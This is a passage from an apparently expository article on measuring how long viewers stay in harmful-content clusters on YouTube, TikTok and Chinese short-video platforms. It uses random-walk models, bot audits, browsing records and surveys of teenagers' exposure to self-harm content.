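For a casual viewer on A, it is

z(A, casual) = 1 + 0.5 × (0.8 z(B, casual) + 0.2 z(B, keen)) + 0.3 × (0.8 z(C, casual) + 0.2 z(C, keen)).

Three videos and two profiles make six states, and the fundamental matrix works exactly as before.

| Start | Tastes fixed | Casual, may become keen | Already keen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 3.71 | 5.01 | 7.25 |
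| C | 2.86 | 3.73 | 6.44 |

Data on first clicks alone would give 3.71 clicks for A, about a quarter too low.

If the profile is instead a count of harmful videos up to a maximum, the average number of clicks before leaving can depend heavily on that maximum. If the chance of leaving at count *n* is 1/(*n* + 1), a maximum of 5 gives an average of 3.3 clicks, a maximum of 50 gives 5.5, and a maximum of 500 gives 7.8. If the average keeps rising with the maximum like this, it mostly reflects very long stays, and the share of viewers still there after 10 or 20 clicks is a better measure.

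This approach suits profiles made of one or two coarse numbers. The smaller YouTube graph has about 15,000 harmful videos, so five profile levels would give about 75,000 states, which power iteration can handle. The 12-number profiles in the film experiments are too detailed for it, because even ten levels for each number would give a trillion profiles for every video. If tastes change little during a session, a researcher can instead keep the profile fixed within each session and compute exit times for a few typical profiles.

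### Retraining on the site's own clicks

Suppose every harmful video on a site recommends one harmful and one neutral video. Viewers prefer the neutral one and would click it twice as often if position didn't matter, but any video gets four times as many clicks in the top position as in the second. If the harmful video starts on top, it gets 4 clicks for every 2 on the neutral one. A model that learns from raw click counts will keep it there, and viewers will take three clicks on average to leave harmful content. If the neutral video starts on top, it gets 8 clicks for every 1 on the harmful one and also stays there, but viewers leave after 1.1 clicks on average. The same viewers and videos can therefore produce two stable rankings with very different exit times.

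On such a site, moving neutral videos to the top for a single training period could lower the risk permanently. Correcting the counts for position, as Google's engineers try to do on YouTube, would also show that viewers prefer the neutral video. But if viewers prefer the harmful one, the correction will return it to the top after someone has moved it down.

In a real system, the new lists depend on every user's clicks, so an exact state would have to contain the whole training dataset. Simulation is the only practical method for such a system, or for a recommender that uses each viewer's full history. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) describes the basic method. A model of the recommender turns a user's history into a list, a model of the user picks from it, and the choice joins the history before the next round. Each simulated path depends on both models,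 the starting history and the number of rounds. When stays can be very long, even simulation can't give a reliable average. For example, if the chance of leaving at click *n* is 1/(*n* + 1), the average rises by about 2.3 clicks each time the researcher runs ten times as many walks.

A simulation can retrain the recommender while keeping users' underlying tastes fixed, as *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) does. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), repeated rounds of recommendation reduced the overall variety of recommended items and amplified existing biases, more strongly for women, who were a minority in the data. *Algorithmic Drift* (2024) addresses harmful content more directly. It labels items harmful or neutral and sorts users into non-radicalised, semi-radicalised and radicalised by the share of harmful items they have interacted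 with, so these user labels too describe only what people watch. Its journal version describes the simulated users as moving by random walk and offers two measures of how far recommendations shift their preferences.

#### The diversity paradox

Some studies find that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied while everyone together concentrates on fewer items. Barlacchi and colleagues tested this "diversity paradox" with data on 1,021 people's Amazon purchases and 366 Last.fm users' music listening. They trained eight kinds of recommender on the early data, then simulated two years of choices, retraining each recommender every month.

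The adoption rate is the chance that a simulated user picks from the recommended list of 20 items. Otherwise, the user picks from a set of 40% generally popular items, 40% items from their own past and 20% items new to them. The team used adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Each user makes as many choices per day as the real person did. The Gini coefficient, used earlier for links, here measures how unevenly a user's choices are spread over the items they have consumed, so a higher value means less diversity.

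At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had lower coefficients, so their listening was more varied. On Amazon, the effect was weaker and depended on the recommender. But the average coefficient rose over time at every fixed adoption rate in both datasets. Suppose the coefficient rises from 0.3 to 0.5 for users who ignore recommendations and from 0.2 to 0.4 for those who always follow them. Comparing the groups at the end suggests that recommendations increase diversity, although both groups' choices have become less diverse. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent increase is "illusory".

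That conclusion goes too far, because diversity also fell among simulated users who never followed a recommendation, so recommendations can't be the only cause. Drawing 40% of the candidates from each user's past encourages repetition. The coefficient also tends to rise as a history gets longer, even if tastes stay the same. For example, someone who always splits their purchases 70:20:10 among three products has a coefficient of 0 after the first purchase and about 0.4 after a hundred. Comparing users with equally long histories at the end of the simulation is therefore a better guide to what recommendations changed.

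The effect on diversity across all users varied more. On Amazon, one recommender raised the Gini coefficient for total purchases per item from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption, while the changes on Last.fm were small. Neither kind of diversity measures exit time, since a varied set of videos can consist entirely of conspiracy theories. But if retraining concentrates links on fewer items, those items' labels and recommendations will affect every exit time more.

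### Evidence from a live platform

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides a good test of the loop, though not with harmful content. It studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms that promoted videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in 2022, the platform raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

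In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Night-time use of the app rose by 14.75% in the treated group relative to the control group, instead of falling. Eight weeks after the campaign, it was still 3.6% higher. Over those eight weeks, the share of recommended videos about games was 3.9% higher than in the control group, and the share about current affairs was 1.3% lower.

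Luo and colleagues explain this by saying that the recommender learned from the campaign about tastes it had underestimated. Random assignment makes the evidence strong that a brief change had lasting effects, but the explanation is less certain. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than games, even though the reminders featured celebrities. People who stay up later may simply watch more game videos at that hour, and the recommender may then follow their behaviour. The experiment can't fully separate a change in the viewers from a change in the recommender, because each affects the other.

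A site could try to estimate such effects before it changes anything. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* proposes training a user model on past interactions, using it to predict how a new recommender would shift users' preferences, and penalising unwanted shifts. The prediction is least reliable for recommenders that differ greatly from those that produced the data.

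A live trial of rewiring would have to continue after the new links had affected training, and preferably after the site had removed them. It would also need separately trained models for the treated and control groups. If both groups share a model, clicks on the new links can change the control group's recommendations too, and the trial may miss part of the effect.

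## Testing the model against what people watch

A random walk is as likely to follow a link to a white supremacist's video as a link to a cookery video in the same position. Most people would probably skip the white supremacist's video, and a few would look for it. The walk can therefore overestimate the time before exit for some viewers and underestimate it for others, even if every link in the graph is correct.

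Testing the assumption directly requires knowing which list a viewer saw and which video they chose. If taste had no influence, people with very different histories would be equally likely to click any given video in the same list. A site can check this in its own logs. Outsiders seldom have both kinds of data, so they use study designs that provide part of it.

| Design | Who picks the videos | What it can show | What it can't show |
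|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts without history | A fixed rule | Where the links lead a new visitor | Effects of personalisation or taste |
| Trained accounts | A fixed rule, after the account has watched chosen videos | How recommendations respond to a history | Whether a person with that history would click |
| Browsing records | Real viewers | What people watch and how they reach it | What they would have watched without recommendations |
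| Counterfactual bots | A real person's record for one bot, a fixed rule for its copies | How far following recommendations departs from what the person watched | How the person would have reacted to the bots' recommendations |
| Experiments on an imitation site | Real viewers, from lists that researchers vary at random | How lists change choices and opinions | Effects over months or years |

### Accounts that follow every recommendation

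Most early audits of YouTube raised concerns about its recommendations. *Systematic review*, a 2022 overview of research on them, found seven studies of extremist content, six of which implicated the recommender in leading people to it. In one study, viewers could get from videos made to counter extremism to extremist videos within two clicks. Some of this work, such as the 2019 walks by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, used no viewing history.

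In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated accounts by having each watch 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political categories, from very left to very right. Each account then opened a random video from the training set and followed the "up next" recommendation up to 20 times.

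On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average slant of the very-right videos that very-right accounts watched rose only from 0.77 to 0.79 along the trail. For very-left accounts, the corresponding figure moved from −0.75 to −0.79. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), an early version of the same audit, reported slightly larger shifts and concluded that recommendations led users to increasingly radical content. The published version describes the shifts as small. The data date from March 2022 or earlier, since the early version appeared that month.

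Recommendations of "problematic" channels rose more clearly, from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, before declining somewhat. About 36% of accounts received at least one such recommendation, compared with 40% of the very-right accounts. The list of 4,150 problematic channels is broad, since it includes socialist and religious conservative channels as well as QAnon ones.

These recommendations were also clustered. The accounts received about 90,000 of them. If these had been spread at random, about 59% of the accounts would have received at least one, but only 36% did, and those accounts received an average of 2.5 each. The share of accounts that had encountered a problematic channel also levelled off around the tenth step, although such recommendations were still more common after that than at the start. Homophily would produce this pattern, but several of the recommendations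 may also have come from a single list.

An account that always accepts the next video imitates autoplay better than it imitates a selective viewer. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on what real users click. Their accounts had also watched videos from only one political category, a narrower history than most people have.

### Records of what people watched

In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues analysed the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019. According to the preprint by Haroon and colleagues, 31.8% of views of extreme videos came from video recommendations and 8.5% from the homepage. About 60% therefore came by other routes, such as links on other websites. On average, people did not watch more radical content as a session went on, although one would expect an increase if recommendations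 were drawing typical viewers into a cluster.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) combined survey answers from 1,181 Americans with records of their browsing in 2020. Most of the exposure to alternative and extremist channels came from a small group of people who already had high levels of gender and racial resentment. They often subscribed to the channels, which prompted YouTube to recommend more videos from them, or arrived through links on other sites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for such videos and rarely followed them.

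This is good evidence that people's tastes affect whether they watch extremist videos. It also means that most sessions with these videos belong to people who are unusually likely to choose another. An exit time calculated from average tastes could badly underestimate how long these people keep watching them.

But a browsing record can't show what would have happened without recommendations. A subscriber may have discovered the channel through a recommendation two years earlier. If 40% of extreme views came from recommendations, removing the recommendations might have prevented most of those views or hardly any, depending on how many viewers would have found the videos anyway.

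### Bots that copy a real viewer

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tried to fill this gap by comparing what a person watched with what the recommender would have supplied. They started with the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans, collected by the measurement company Nielsen from October 2021 to December 2022. Of these people, 4,583 had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, and the main experiment used the histories of 125.

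For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then copied the person's next 60 videos. The other three followed recommendations. One always took the top video in the sidebar, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. The team ran the bots in early 2023 and repeated the test two or three times for most histories.

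Heavy viewers of far-right content were deliberately oversampled. They supplied 93 of the 125 histories in the sample but only 1.12% of those available. The most extreme group contained only 17 histories.

Each video was given the partisan score of its channel. The scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.08, and videos scoring above 0.16 counted as far-right. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. In the regression, the basic gap was 0.029 for bots that chose the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for a random homepage video. Each far-right video in the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 or 0.003, so 20 would add about 0.05. The gap did not change as the bots watched more videos.

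Hosseinmardi and colleagues also found that people who had watched several far-right videos in quick succession went on to watch more partisan videos than the bots did. This suggests that such bursts reflect a change in what the person wants and that the recommender does not overreact to them. The main result was similar for heavy viewers of far-left content, and for bots that subscribed to the person's three most-visited channels.

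This is strong evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not, on average, making desktop viewing more partisan in early 2023. It doesn't cover viewing on phones or the period before YouTube changed its recommender in 2019.

Exits can also be slow even when the recommender has a moderating effect. Suppose a person picks far-right videos 90% of the time, while a bot following recommendations gets them 70% of the time. The recommendations are more moderate than the person's own choices, but the bot still takes an average of 3.3 clicks to leave far-right content, and about one stay in six lasts more than five clicks.

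Another reason for caution is that YouTube was already recommending videos to the person while they built up their watch history. If those recommendations shaped their preferences, the experiment would count the effect as the person's own choice. The regression also explains only 3% to 7% of the variation in the gap, so the average could hide bots that ended up with more extreme videos than the person they copied.

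### Forgetting time and exit time

Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran a second experiment to measure how quickly recommendations adjust when someone loses interest in far-right videos. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from the watch history of one of 44 heavy far-right viewers, then switched to the history of someone who mostly watched moderate content. The "forgetting time" is the number of videos a bot watches after the switch before its recommendations look like those of a moderate viewer with no far-right history.

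The sidebar became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, and far-right recommendations disappeared from it between the 30th and the 40th. This took no more videos for bots with a longer far-right history. The homepage also became roughly neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90, and a longer history slowed the change.

Exit time ends at the first neutral item, and forgetting time is counted from there. The researchers took the bot out of far-right content themselves and then counted the moderate videos it watched, so the 30 videos don't measure how soon recommendations would have led it out.

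The number of clicks before exit can be large even when the effect of past viewing on recommendations is short-lived, and vice versa. On a graph with fixed links, the list depends only on the current video, so earlier videos don't affect it, but a walk can still take hundreds of clicks to leave a tight cluster. On a personalised site, a viewer might leave on the first click and keep seeing far-right recommendations for another 30 videos.

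Forgetting time matters more for returns, and therefore for total exposure. Suppose that 20% of the sidebar is far-right just after a viewer leaves far-right content, and that this share falls steadily to zero over 30 videos. A viewer who clicks at random then has a 96% chance of returning to far-right content before the share reaches zero. If the share starts at 2%, the chance is 27%. If sessions average ten videos, 30 videos span about three sessions, so the effect would continue into later sessions.

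A researcher could calculate an exit time from the main experiment by taking the bots whose copied history ended with a far-right video and counting how many recommendations each followed before its first video that was not far-right. Hosseinmardi and colleagues report average partisan scores instead.

### The amplification paradox

Several audits found that blindly following recommendations leads to more extreme videos, but browsing records suggested that recommendations were not the main reason people watched them. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* uses a simulation to show how both findings can be true.

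The simulation has 600 users, arranged from left to right, and 600 items in five political topics. There are 200 centre items and 75 at each extreme. Each item has a utility for each user, which is how much it appeals to them. Centre items appeal to many users, and extreme items appeal strongly to a few. The recommender finds the ten users whose histories are most similar to the current user's and suggests 20 items based on what those ten have consumed.

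Each user first makes about 60 choices, favouring items with high utility, to give the recommender some data. The researchers then replace one user's history with a single item and let the user choose again in one of two ways.

If the user picks at random, as an audit account does, extreme items become more common over time wherever the user starts. For a user who starts with a far-right item, far-right items rise from about 13% of recommendations at the first step to 17% at the twentieth. They make up 12.5% of the catalogue, so their share rises from roughly chance level to about a third above it.

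When users' choices depend on utility, those who start in the centre rarely see or choose extreme items. On average, the recommender reduces users' consumption of extreme items compared with choosing from the whole catalogue according to taste, even though a random walk that ignores users' tastes reaches more and more of these items through the same recommendations.

The difference comes partly from how viewers choose. Suppose a list has 3 far-right items and 17 others. A viewer who picks at random chooses a far-right item 15% of the time. A viewer who finds far-right items a tenth as appealing as the others chooses one 1.7% of the time. Over 20 such lists, the first viewer has a 96% chance of picking at least one far-right item, and the second has a 30% chance.

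The choice also affects later lists. When an account picks a far-right item at random, its history becomes more like those of users who enjoy such items, so the recommender suggests more of what those users have consumed. This doesn't happen to someone who skips the item. The researchers point out that the same would happen with harmless niche subjects, such as Japanese carpentry, because nothing in the model depends on the content being extreme.

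The paper calls the model an "existence proof" because it shows that one simple set of assumptions can explain both findings. The paper tests only one set of parameters and keeps each user's tastes fixed. If recommendations changed tastes, the standard for amplification would shift too, because that standard compares consumption with what users already like.

Real recommendations don't always drift towards niche content. The MythTriage audit found fewer videos supporting opioid myths at deeper levels of recommendations, and the counterfactual bots of 2023 did not become more partisan as they went on. So although the paradox is a good explanation of why older audits and browsing records disagreed, it isn't a general rule about where blind walks end up.

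### How taste changes one viewer's stay

The random walk can include a viewer's taste by giving harmful items a weight, *w*, and neutral items a weight of 1. The model multiplies each link's click probability by the weight of the item it leads to, then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the three-video example, viewers on A click B, C and a neutral video with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For a keen viewer with a weight of 4, these become 2, 1.2 and 0.2 before rescaling, and the chance of leaving falls from 20% to 0.2/3.4, or about 6%. For a reluctant viewer with a weight of 1/4, it rises to 50%.

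Solving the same equations as before gives the average number of clicks before exit.

| Viewer | Weight on harmful videos | From A or B | From C | Still there ten clicks after starting on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 1/4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | about 1 in 7,000 |
| Indifferent | 1 | 3.7 | 2.9 | about 1 in 28 |
| Keen | 4 | 10.5 | 9.4 | more than 1 in 3 |

The site and its recommendations are the same in every row. If 95% of the sessions that start on A belong to reluctant viewers and 5% to keen ones, the average stay is 2.3 clicks, below the 3.7 that the random walk predicts. But the keen viewers account for 23% of the harmful videos watched before exit. If keen viewers start half of the sessions, which is plausible for a channel with many subscribers, the average stay rises to 6.1 clicks.

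A viewer's taste makes no difference when every item in a list is equally unappealing. If all five recommendations are harmful and have the same weight, rescaling restores the original probabilities, so a reluctant viewer can leave only by closing the site, searching or going elsewhere. Lists like these produce the scores in the hundreds on the rebuilt YouTube graphs. The most useful measurement for such clusters is how often people abandon the list.

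### How strongly taste affects real choices

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the few direct tests of whether people choose videos at random. The researchers built a YouTube-like site with real videos and recommendations. In the first three of their four experiments, participants watched an opening video and then chose from four recommendations, up to four times. Some participants got sets in which two of the four videos shared the political slant of the one they had just watched, and others got sets in which three did.

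Liberal and conservative participants watched videos supporting their own side only 4.1 to 5.3 percentage points more often than they would have by choosing at random. On an evenly split list, a weight of 1.2 would produce roughly the same excess. In the three-video example, a viewer starting at A exits after 3.3 clicks on average with a weight of 1/1.2 and 4.2 with a weight of 1.2, compared with 3.7 for an indifferent viewer. The random walk is therefore a reasonable approximation for tastes of this strength.

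However, these videos were about gun control and the minimum wage, and the participants had agreed to watch them for a study. The browsing records suggest that people differ far more in their willingness to watch extremist channels, so the random walk is probably much less accurate for those channels.

#### Effects on opinions

Liu and colleagues ran the experiments mainly to test whether slanted recommendations change people's minds. They recruited 8,883 people in total for four experiments: one on gun control that began in June 2021, two on the minimum wage that began in April 2022, and another on the minimum wage in May 2024. They measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

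Slanted lists clearly changed what people watched, but nearly all the effects on opinions were too small to distinguish from zero. The largest exception was a shift of 0.05 among moderates who started with a conservative video in one of the minimum-wage experiments. The first three experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. In the fourth, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the increase made no detectable difference.

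This is good evidence against large, immediate effects on most people. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months of exposure or on a small, susceptible group. If 1% of participants had moved halfway along the scale and nobody else had moved, the average would have changed by only 0.005, far too little to detect.

Other kinds of exposure may have stronger effects. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) bases the finding in its title on simulations and experiments with hundreds of people, using rankings that changed in response to what participants did. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain on a field experiment on X during the 2024 US election, a researcher argues that changing the political slant of what people see often does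 little, whereas changing how much hostility they see has a measurable effect. The researcher also warns that the experiment ran at the most heated point of the campaign and measured only short-term effects.

### Small averages and concentrated risk

Videos can cause harm without changing anyone's political opinions. For example, a video that encourages self-harm may be dangerous to a vulnerable teenager, and few of the people who see such content were looking for it.

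*Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content* (Bear, Soneson and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 11- to 18-year-olds at 49 English schools and colleges, mostly in Liverpool and Oxfordshire. Nearly all the answers date from February and March 2025. Of the 28,797 students who answered the question, 34.5% had come across content about self-harm online in the past month. Among those who had and who said how they came across it, 66.2% said it had appeared in their feed or as a suggestion, and 7.5% had searched for it. Students could give more than one answer.

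The University of Oxford's *New study reveals a third of adolescents have seen self-harm content online* (2026), the July press release, attributes the 66.2% to algorithmically suggested feeds. But students ticked a broader answer, "It appeared in my feed or was suggested while I was browsing", which could include posts from accounts they had chosen to follow. "Content about self-harm" could also include advice on recovery, and Bear and colleagues did not ask what kind students had seen.

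The random walk doesn't account for users' tastes, but this is a smaller problem here because a feed can show people content they would never have chosen. Total exposure from neutral starting points is also a more useful measure than time before exit, since most of these students came across the content unintentionally.

More than half of the students who had seen self-harm content had seen it only once or twice. Another 18.5% of them had seen it several times, which is 6.4% of everyone who answered. Of all those who answered, 23.5% of trans and gender-diverse students had seen it several times, compared with 3.5% of boys.

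Students who had only searched for the content, or had found it by a mixture of routes, made up 15% of those exposed. More than 40% of this group had seen it several times, so they accounted for at least 31% of the students with frequent exposure. Bear and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which searching leads to more recommendations. The figures fit that explanation, but the same pattern would appear if the most distressed students both searched more and noticed more. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't separate these explanations.

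Still, between 45% and 69% of the frequently exposed students were in neither of those groups. Taste and deliberate searching explain some of the concentration of risk, but many of these students had apparently not sought the content out.

A separate survey of 1,825 people aged 13 to 17 suggests even heavier exposure for some teenagers. It was commissioned by the Molly Rose Foundation (2026), a British suicide-prevention charity that campaigns for stricter regulation. Of those who had seen content that encourages or promotes suicide, 22% had seen it ten or more times. Neither survey recorded how far apart these encounters were, so neither can show how long anyone took to get away from the content once it appeared.

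## Measuring escape in short-video feeds

A feed such as TikTok's "For You" page shows one video at a time, and the app chooses the next one when the viewer swipes. Outside researchers therefore have no links from which to build a recommendation graph. They can still record the sequence of videos and estimate the expected time before exit from how many harmful ones appear in a row.

### Estimating exit time from a recording

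The researcher labels every video in the recording as harmful or neutral. A run is an unbroken series of harmful videos that ends when a neutral one appears. The average run length is the average time before exit for viewers who have just entered harmful content.

Suppose recordings of several viewers contain ten runs of harmful videos. Four lasted one video, two lasted two, one lasted three and one lasted five. The other two were still going when the recordings ended, after two and four videos. For each length, the researcher takes the runs that reached it and have a next video on record, then calculates the share in which that next video was also harmful.

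| Harmful videos so far | Runs with a next video on record | Next video also harmful | Chance of continuing | Share of all runs that go further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the chances up to that row. Every run has at least one video, so the average length is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.24 + 0.24, or 2.44 videos. This calculation uses the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. An unfinished run counts at every length before the recording stopped and is left out after that.

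Leaving out the two unfinished runs gives an average of 2.0, which is too low because long runs are the most likely to be unfinished. Treating them as complete gives 2.2. This is the correct average for how many harmful videos these viewers saw in a row, but it depends on when they stopped watching as well as on the feed. If we assume a constant chance of leaving at each swipe, we divide the 20 swipes from harmful videos by the 8 exits and get 2.5.

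The estimates in the lower rows of the table are very uncertain. For six continuations out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true chance of continuing is 26% to 88%, and for one out of one it is 2.5% to 100%. If the run of five had also been unfinished, the last column would never reach zero and the data would not determine an average. Capping each run at five videos, as the bubble radius does with walks, gives an average of 2.44 whether or not that run was finished.

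The method assumes that when a recording ends is unrelated to how much longer the run would have lasted. This is reasonable for an audit account that always stops after two hours, but doubtful for real viewers. Someone who closes the app when every video is about self-harm would probably have seen several more, which would make the estimate too low. If a recording starts in the middle of a run, the time before the recording is unknown, and the simplest solution is to leave that run out.

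### What counts as leaving

Small labelling errors can make long runs of harmful videos look much shorter than they are. If 95% of harmful videos are followed by another harmful one, the average run is 20 videos. If the labeller also mistakes one harmful video in twenty for a neutral one, the measured chance of continuing falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the measured average run falls to about 10 videos.

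Advertisements can also cut runs short. If the app shows one after every four videos and the researcher labels it neutral, no run of harmful videos can be longer than four, so it makes more sense to skip advertisements when counting. A researcher can also require several neutral videos in a row before recording an exit, or report total exposure, which doesn't depend on how an exit is defined.

Runs also differ in how long they take to watch. In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded two people using short-video apps. One watched each video for 7.8 seconds on average and the other for 21.9 seconds. Five harmful videos in a row would take the first person about 40 seconds and the second nearly two minutes, so an audit should report both the number of videos and the viewing time.

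Harmful videos can look clustered even when their order is random, if their share of the feed changes over time. Suppose 5% of videos are harmful in the first hour and 25% in the second, in random order within each hour. Overall, 15% of videos are harmful, but about 22% of the videos that follow a harmful one are harmful too. Shuffling the videos within short stretches of the recording and measuring the runs of harmful videos again shows how much of the runs' length comes from such changes.

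### The viewer's behaviour is part of the measurement

An analyst can compute exit times on a graph with fixed links without knowing how long anyone watches each video. In a personalised feed, however, watch time affects which video comes next. Suppose a viewer who watches harmful videos to the end gets another one 70% of the time, and a viewer who skips them gets another one 40% of the time. The average run of harmful videos is 3.3 for the first viewer and 1.7 for the second.

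A different feed might show another harmful video 40% of the time whatever the viewer does. Recordings of people who skip would give an exit time of 1.7 for both feeds, although only one of them responds to skipping. An exit time is therefore incomplete without a description of the behaviour that produced it, and recording two contrasting behaviours is much more informative than recording one.

### Bubble escape potential

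In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a measure on this kind of contrast. They argue that a filter bubble is more severe if a user tries to leave and still sees little variety. Counting the categories in someone's feed can't show this, because a person with narrow tastes may be getting what they want.

The experiments tested the idea on films and books, using the MovieLens and Amazon datasets. A language model simulated 200 users, with tastes drawn from real users' histories. Every user was instructed to explore things outside their tastes in one simulation and to rely heavily on the recommender in the other. Each simulation ran for eight rounds, and between rounds the recommender learned from the users' new choices.

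For each round, the researchers count the different categories in each user's recommendations and add up the counts. Bubble escape potential is the average over all rounds of

(total for users who explore) / (total for users who rely on the recommender).

If the explorers see an average of 12 categories and the others see 8, the ratio is 1.5. Feng and colleagues expect the ratio to be at least 1 and treat lower values as signs of a worse bubble. The ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability, although they describe it as a probability of escape. It also doesn't measure how many items a user would see before leaving.

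The bigger problem is that a low ratio can have two opposite causes. A recommender would score 1, the worst expected value, whether it showed everyone the same two categories or all 18 categories on a site. The ratio also stays the same when variety rises by the same proportion for both groups. Feng and colleagues count this as an advantage, but it means the ratio can fail to reflect a large improvement for people who never explore.

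This affects one of the paper's main findings, that adding a little randomness to recommendations does little to relieve filter bubbles. If random items add three new categories to both feeds in the example, the explorers see 15 categories and the others see 11. Both groups see more variety, but the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.36. The finding may therefore be partly a result of the formula. Reporting the two counts beside the ratio would make this easy to check.

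Feng and colleagues' instructions also change users' activity as well as their desire to explore. Explorers have the highest activity level and other users the lowest, so a recommender has more choices to learn from among explorers. A cleaner comparison would give both groups the same number of choices.

### PersonaAct on three Chinese platforms

Zhao and colleagues adapted the idea to live short-video apps. They collected 1,719 videos from two people's browsing and recorded how long each person watched and whether they liked, commented or shared. They used an automated interviewer to ask both people about their habits and write a profile of each. They then trained a model to predict what each person would do from a video's images and sound, and used it to operate accounts on Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou.

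#### Narrowing on new accounts

The team ran the two simulated people, Persona A and Persona B, on new Bilibili accounts and counted how many different categories appeared in each stretch of 50 videos. After 800 interactions on Bilibili, that count had fallen by 20% for Persona A and 40% for Persona B.

A recommender that knows nothing about a new user has good reason to try many subjects at first, so we should expect any personalised feed to narrow somewhat. The experiment needs a comparison account that watches every video for the same length of time. If that account's feed also lost 20% of its categories, Persona A's behaviour would explain none of the fall. A 40% fall could also leave plenty of variety, such as a drop from 30 categories to 18.

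#### Reversing the persona

To test escape, each persona used an account for 400 videos, then reversed its behaviour for another 400. A video that the original persona would have watched for longer than 90% of others now got a very short viewing, and vice versa. If P is the share of videos in each category before the change, Q the share afterwards and M the average of the two, then

escape potential = ½ × the sum of P log₂(P/M) + ½ × the sum of Q log₂(Q/M).

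This quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the mix of categories stays the same and 1 if the two phases have no category in common. A feed that replaced a third of its videos with ones from new categories would score 0.33. The measure has the same name as the ratio used by Feng and colleagues, but the two scales are not comparable.

| Platform | Persona A | Persona B |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
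| Douyin | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that Bilibili responds most readily to a change in behaviour and that Douyin was especially slow to respond to Persona B. They label Douyin as TikTok, but Douyin is a separate app for mainland China, so the result may not apply to TikTok.

Chance could account for much of the lowest score. Two random samples of 400 videos from an unchanged feed would score about 0.09 if the feed drew evenly on 100 categories. There must be many categories, since Persona A's ten most common ones on Bilibili covered only about half of the videos in the first phase. With only one account per platform, differences as small as 0.29 against 0.27 can't be used to rank the platforms. A second account that kept its original behaviour for all 800 videos would show how much a feed changes by itself.

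As with the ratio, a low score has two possible explanations. The feed may have learned the persona's tastes and failed to unlearn them, which means the persona was in a bubble. Or the feed may never have adapted to the persona, so there was no bubble to escape.

The simulated viewers also make errors in predicting viewing time. For Persona A, the average error was 5.1 seconds, and half of that person's real viewings lasted no more than 5 seconds. For Persona B, the average error was 19.08 seconds, compared with 19.09 for a general-purpose model without the training, although the training reduced the proportional error. Removing the interview-based profile raised Persona A's proportional error by only 2.6%, so nearly all the benefit came from training on recorded behaviour.

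None of these scores is an exit time, but the same recordings could provide one. On Bilibili, comedy fell from 70 of Persona A's 400 videos to 25 after the reversal. The positions of those 25 in the feed would show whether comedy disappeared after the first hundred videos or kept returning until the end. The YouTube bots' "forgetting time" captures a similar distinction.

### Audits with staged teenage accounts

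Campaign groups have run simpler tests on TikTok itself, with staff posing as teenagers. The Center for Countering Digital Harm (CCDH) published one of them, *The Looks Trap*, on November 19, 2026. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers posed as 13-year-old boys on six accounts in the US, the UK and Ireland. They paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle building, and recorded 6,781 recommended posts over two hours of scrolling.

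The audit focused on "looksmaxxing", a trend in which young men try to change their appearance, sometimes by going on extreme diets, taking unregulated drugs or deliberately injuring their faces. By the second hour, seven in ten posts concerned body image or looksmaxxing. CCDH judged that one in four broke TikTok's rules, or about one every 29 seconds. Five of the six accounts received at least one post about suicide or self-harm, and researchers said three had fallen into a "rabbit hole" of such content.

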